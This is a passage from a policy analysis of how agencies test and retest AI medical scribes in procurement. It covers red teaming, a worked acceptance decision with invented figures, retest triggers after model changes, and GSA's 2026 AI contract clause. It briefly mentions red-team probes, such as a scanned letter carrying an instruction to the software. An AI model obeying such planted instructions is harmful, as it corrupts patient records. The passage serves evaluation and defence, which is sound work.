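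Testing also doesn't have to slow adoption much. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, later ran a national scribe programme that included vendor testing and live demonstrations. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that more than 10,000 providers registered within two weeks of its launch. In an independent evaluation, about three-quarters of clinicians said the tools saved them time, and roughly a fifth of those used that time to see or take on more patients.

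Falk's point about age is a good reason not to judge today's scribes by a test of older ones, but it supports running a new test more than giving the red-team results less weight. Fox and colleagues still found frequent errors in commercial scribes in 2026. The agency can use a field trial to measure how many errors doctors catch in review. Until it does, it shouldn't assume that they catch nearly all of them.

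A more general objection is that red teaming can become what Feffer and colleagues call "security theater" if an agency treats the event itself as proof of safety. This objection and Falk's are both strong reasons not to score a supplier on an old total of findings, but neither is a good reason to ignore a dangerous failure that agency staff reproduced last week on the version in the bid.

### A worked decision for a clinical summary tool

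Suppose a federal hospital network wants a tool that summarizes a long patient record in one page before an appointment. It has three bids. Based on market research, it judges that each product has a 30% chance of being unacceptable. The figures in this example are invented.

The solicitation contains three gates:

- The supplier must have a current security authorisation that covers the servers holding patient records.
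- No more than 15 of 500 summaries may contain a serious error, in a test on hidden records with no retakes.
- No summary may contain another patient's information. If this happens in at least three of ten replays, the supplier has ten working days to fix it and must then get through 40 new variants without a failure.

The remaining bids compete on price, ease of use and failure rate in assigned red-team tasks, in that order of importance. Sixty clinicians spend equal time on each of the three products without knowing which is which.

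| Evidence | Bid A | Bid B | Bid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | Current | Current | Current |
| Red-team findings | 140 | 210 | 60 |
| Another patient's information | Yes, in 8 of 10 replays | Not found | Not found |
| Summaries with a serious error, out of 500 | 9 | 12 | 27 |

Bid C has the fewest red-team findings but fails the fixed test. Its summaries are so short that they gave testers little to object to, but they leave out important facts. The supplier may complain that the crowd found its product the safest, but the number of findings was never an evaluation factor, and 27 errors is well over the published limit.

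Bid A has the best score on the fixed test, but it sometimes merges the records of patients who share a name. After its supplier makes a fix, the fault reappears in two of the 40 new variants. The agency rejects the bid because its lead on the fixed test, 9 errors against 12, could easily be chance, while merging records breaches a written requirement. If the supplier protests, the agency can produce the replay logs and show that every bidder had the same rule and the same opportunity to fix a failure.

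Only Bid B remains, and it has the most findings. Graders sort the 210 reports into 31 types. The most serious is that the tool lists discontinued drugs as current when the record contradicts itself. No gate covers this failure, and serious errors of all kinds are within the limit on the fixed test, so the agency makes fixing it a condition of the contract. The tool must handle at least 27 of 30 new cases correctly before any clinic uses it, and the agency will withhold part of the payment until it does. Six other types, all involving scanned letters, go to the people planning the field trial so they can check more records of that kind. Nine reports that nobody could reproduce stay on file as background.

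The agency then uses the earlier percentages for the fixed test and the red team to estimate the chance that Bid B is unacceptable. It has decided to accept a product only if that chance is below 10%.

| Evidence about Bid B | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | 30% |
| Passes the fixed test | 20% ÷ 90% = 0.22 | 8.7% |
| Serious red-team findings | 90% ÷ 70% = 1.29 | 10.9% |
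| Has a security authorisation | About 1 for clinical accuracy | 10.9% |
| Passes the field trial | 40% ÷ 90% = 0.44 | 5.2% |

After the first three results, the estimate is slightly above the limit. Without the red-team findings, it would be below the limit, so even weak evidence affects the decision here. The security authorisation was necessary, but it doesn't change the estimate.

The agency awards the contract for a trial in four clinics, and acceptance for the rest of the network depends on the result. The supplier must fix the drug-list fault first, so that the trial uses the version other clinics would receive. Over eight weeks, auditors compare 400 summaries with the underlying records and check which errors the doctors noticed. The agency set the pass mark before the trial and estimated that 90% of acceptable tools would pass, but so would 40% of unacceptable ones, because a trial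 of this size can miss rare errors. Bid B passes, which lowers the estimated probability that its tool is unacceptable to about 5%.

The contracting officer accepts the tool and records the assumptions in the file. The decision would be the same for any starting estimate up to about 47%. An agency that started at 50% would still be at 11% after the same evidence, and would have to extend the trial or keep the tool in the four clinics.

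## Testing again when the supplier changes the model

A contracting officer accepts an AI scribe based on tests of one version, and the supplier may replace that version a month later. If that happens, the acceptance stays in the contract file and doctors see the same screen, but the test results are for a version no longer in use.

The company that sold the scribe may not know about the change either. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal suppliers, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a company using someone else's model will often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. Some changes don't involve a new model. The supplier may rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect the scribe to patient records or start sending short visits to a cheaper model. The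 hospital can cause the same problem by editing a note template.

### How much a change can matter

Asgari and colleagues' study provides some of the clearest numbers, although it compared set-ups of one model rather than successive models. Adding a step before note-writing raised major hallucinations from about one per six notes to an average of one per note. A supplier could make a similar change in an afternoon without calling it a new version.

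Williams and colleagues' study of OpenAI's releases is more relevant to whole new models, though it covers general chat and not medicine. Prompts that had caused trouble before were barely better than chance at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, while an ordinary sample of conversations was usually right. An agency that tests a new version only with its old red-team attacks may therefore learn little about whether ordinary notes have got better or worse.

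When Balazadeh and colleagues retested failures months later, most recurred, but about a quarter didn't, either by chance or because of an unannounced change. A confirmed failure is therefore a good test case for the next version, but it isn't evidence about that version until someone replays it there.

### What still holds after a change

Some things survive almost any change, including the written requirements, the list of harms and the operational profile. The test results are less durable.

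| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Certificates for the company and for unchanged servers; results for speech recognition, if that is a separate component | The whole fixed test, every confirmed red-team failure, a new red-team round and an audit of signed notes |
| Standing instructions or note template | Security evidence; results for speech recognition | The fixed test and confirmed failures, plus red-teaming of the parts of the note that changed |
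| Content filters | Results for functions that the filter doesn't touch | Failures that the old filter stopped, and a check for new refusals or missing text |
| New data source, such as patient records | Results for speech recognition | The fixed test with records attached, the check for mixed-up patients, the security boundary, and red-teaming with misleading documents |
| New servers or subcontractor | Accuracy results, once a small sample confirms that the notes haven't changed | Security evidence |

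Field trials are the hardest evidence to classify. The time doctors save probably carries over from one version to the next, but so do their checking habits. After six months with a reliable scribe, they will check its successor just as lightly, even if the successor's drafts are worse. The agency should therefore audit some signed notes, as well as the drafts, soon after any change of model.

### Deciding what triggers a retest

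A trigger that is too broad is almost as useless as none. GSA's June 2026 draft AI contract clause defined a material change to include any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that any software change could do that, and wanted a standard based on risk. It pointed out that people update parts of a modern system several times a day and that automated tools may adjust them several times an hour. The association has an interest in fewer notices, but a hospital that received thousands of them would probably miss the one about a new model.

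Triggers for retesting are easier to define by component. A hospital network might require a full retest of its AI scribe when the supplier changes the model, the standing instructions, the note template, the speech recognition or the data the scribe can read. If the supplier changes a filter, the network might require only the affected test cases to be rerun. The supplier could log other changes, such as a new button or extra server capacity, without a retest.

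Two triggers for a retest shouldn't depend on the supplier's notice. One is a scheduled date, because ten changes that are each too small to need a retest can add up to a different product. M-25-22 already calls for contracts to provide for regular evaluation, so the agency can run the full test on one of those dates. The other is an unexpected result in the agency's own monitoring, so the network should continue its field trial's weekly audit of drafts and retest whenever the audit reaches the limit for a pause.

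### Running the retest

The process starts before acceptance, when the agency records exactly what it tested. The record should identify every model, the instructions, filters, template, speech recognition, connected data, dates and settings. A supplier that considers its instructions secret can instead provide a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. Each note should also carry a label showing which version drafted it. Without that label, the hospital would have the same difficulty as the veterans' health system, which couldn't tell which records AI had helped to write.

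The agency then runs the new version on the fixed test while the old one is still in service. Suppose the old scribe made serious errors in 5 of the 500 notes and the new one in 14. The new version passes, because the limit is 15. But if both versions failed on only three of the same cases, the new one failed on 11 that the old one got right, and the old one failed on only 2 that the new one got right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The new version is probably worse, yet the supplier can point out that it met the published limit. An agency that wants to reject such a version needs a second rule in the contract, for example that a replacement must not do significantly worse than the version it replaces.

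Some of those differences would appear even if the model had not changed, because an LLM may fail on different cases each time it runs. Running the old version again on a sample of the cases shows how much of the difference is due to chance. The agency should also replace some of the recordings if the supplier's servers have already received them.

An agency that retests often will sometimes reject a good version. A scribe with a true error rate of 2% has a 95% chance of passing the 500-note test once. If the supplier releases four such versions in a year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one fails. The agency should decide beforehand whether to allow one more test on fresh cases after a narrow failure.

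The new red-team round can be much smaller than the first if it concentrates on what changed. For example, if an AI medical scribe can now read patient records, testers might try two patients with the same name, an outdated medication list or a scanned letter containing an instruction to the software. They should still spend part of the session exploring freely, since a new model can fail in ways unrelated to the reason for the upgrade.

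A clean result from a small round rules out only fairly common failures. Suppose 20 clinicians make 15 attempts each and find nothing. If attempts by the same person have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 125 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.4%. That limit applies only to the kind of input they tried.

If the new version fails, the simplest remedy is to keep the old one until the supplier fixes the fault. If the new version is already in use, the agency should switch back, check on a short set of cases that the old version still works with the current record system, and have clinicians review the notes written with the new version. If the old version has a security hole that the new one closed, the hospital may have to suspend the scribe and have doctors write their own notes.

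An agency can go back to the old model only while that model is still available. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a recent example. On 30 September, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled one of its evaluation tools to shut down the same day, so a team that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while running them.

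Grading could take up most of the 61 days. If two clinicians grade each of 500 notes and take 15 minutes per note, grading takes 250 hours. Eight clinicians who can each spare four hours a week would need nearly eight weeks. The agency should arrange the graders' time before it receives a notice.

### GSA's contract clause

In late September 2026, GSA issued a clause that gives federal buyers some of the rights this procedure needs. It took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

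GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases of LLMs, chatbots and other tools in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An AI scribe bought through GSA would very likely be covered. A hospital that buys another way can copy the terms, as Zava recommends that private companies do.

As Will describes the clause, the government may use automated tests to check whether an LLM is truthful, safe and free of bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may add its own criteria. It may also suspend use of the LLM at any time. The supplier must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate or truthful. If the government terminates an order for cause, the supplier is liable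 for the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of that order's value.

GSA published two drafts before the final clause. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out in March, and the second came out on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two.

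| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated government tests | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | Same right | Right kept |
| Tools for running those tests | Supplier must provide them | Supplier must provide them | Supplier must make best efforts |
| Truthful output | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Supplier must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |
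| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Notice of a harmful change | Seven days after identifying it | Seven days | Seven days |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A percentage of contract value, which the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |

GSA relaxed most of the suppliers' duties between June and September, but it kept its right to test and broadened its right to suspend. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes several critics of the drafts who were relieved by the changes, including Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. She welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable.

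The seven-day notice gives a hospital limited protection because the seven days begin when the supplier identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. Suppose a network records 2,000 visits a day and a change raises the share of drafts with a serious error from 2% to 5%. In seven days, the scribe would write about 420 more drafts with serious errors. If the supplier never tests for accuracy, it may never identify the problem, and the seven days would then never begin. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the harm it found, which is roughly the information an organiser needs to plan a small red-team round.

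The term most useful for retesting, which has attracted less attention, requires the supplier to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one before replacing it. This access must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft had the same periods but didn't define "major" or "minor", so a hospital should define them in its own order. If another company controls the model's retirement, the supplier only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava warns that an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own test cases.

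The clause also requires suppliers to provide a summary of which models handled a request, if their systems record this. The version label for each note could come from that summary.

The testing right is for automated assessments, and neither the March draft nor Will's and Zava's accounts of the final clause mention human red teaming. The fixed test fits the wording reasonably well, since software can play the recordings and clinicians can grade the notes afterwards. Nurses improvising attacks on the live product fit it less well, and a supplier's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. An agency that wants to repeat its crowdsourced exercise after each major version should have the order state that it may do so, with the number of testers and hours.

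The clause sets no pass mark either. A supplier that made reasonable efforts could argue that it complied even if its new version failed the hospital's test. The hospital therefore needs to put its own error limit in the contract and state that the limit applies to every later version.

### Objections to undisclosed tests

Under the March draft, GSA had no duty to reveal its tests. The June draft required disclosure only when the government used biased output as grounds for action against the supplier. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), from a trade group (BSA) whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that companies can't design a product to meet a specification they haven't seen. BSA also complained that the draft put no limit on the scope, frequency or method of testing. It asked GSA to use public, widely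 accepted benchmarks, give advance notice and test less often.

The Association for Competitive Technology added that a company might not learn how the government had tested its model until the government was already trying to end the contract. It predicted that suppliers would charge more to cover this risk and that small firms without large legal departments would stay away. It also feared that agencies could change the tests for political reasons.

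The main reply is that suppliers can train for a test they have seen. A scribe company with the 500 recordings could adjust its software's instructions until all 500 notes were correct, and the software could still omit allergies from the next patient's note. M-25-22 tells agencies to keep independent evaluation data away from suppliers for much the same reason. The association acknowledged the problem of companies building models only to pass a particular test.

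As a compromise, the association sensibly asked that, when the parties sign the contract, they have a high-level description of the tests, which needn't include the test cases. A hospital could publish its definition of a serious error, the grading instructions, the mix of visits and the limit of 15 errors, and keep only the recordings secret. The supplier would then know what it had to achieve without knowing the answers. The association also wanted the description never to change. That would go too far if it stopped the hospital from adding cases after a nurse discovers a new kind of failure, so the hospital could fix the definition and the limit but reserve the right to add recordings.

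BSA's request for public benchmarks is harder to accept. BSA suggested relying on existing protocols such as FedRAMP where they apply, but FedRAMP assesses security, not whether a note is correct. Advance notice is reasonable for a large test that might slow the service, but it would undermine a small weekly check, which is partly meant to find unannounced changes.

The objection to secret tests is strongest when people disagree about the right answer. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and that people could interpret it very differently. If a secret test measures something so vague, a supplier has to guess what would pass. Clinicians can usually agree on whether a note has the right dose, so a hospital that publishes its grading rule can keep its recordings secret with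 much less risk of grading arbitrarily.

Suppliers that don't control the model have a separate complaint. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to require notice only of changes a supplier knows about or could reasonably discover. That limit may be fair to a small scribe company, but it leaves the hospital more dependent on its own tests, because a change the supplier couldn't discover can still put a wrong dose in a patient's record.
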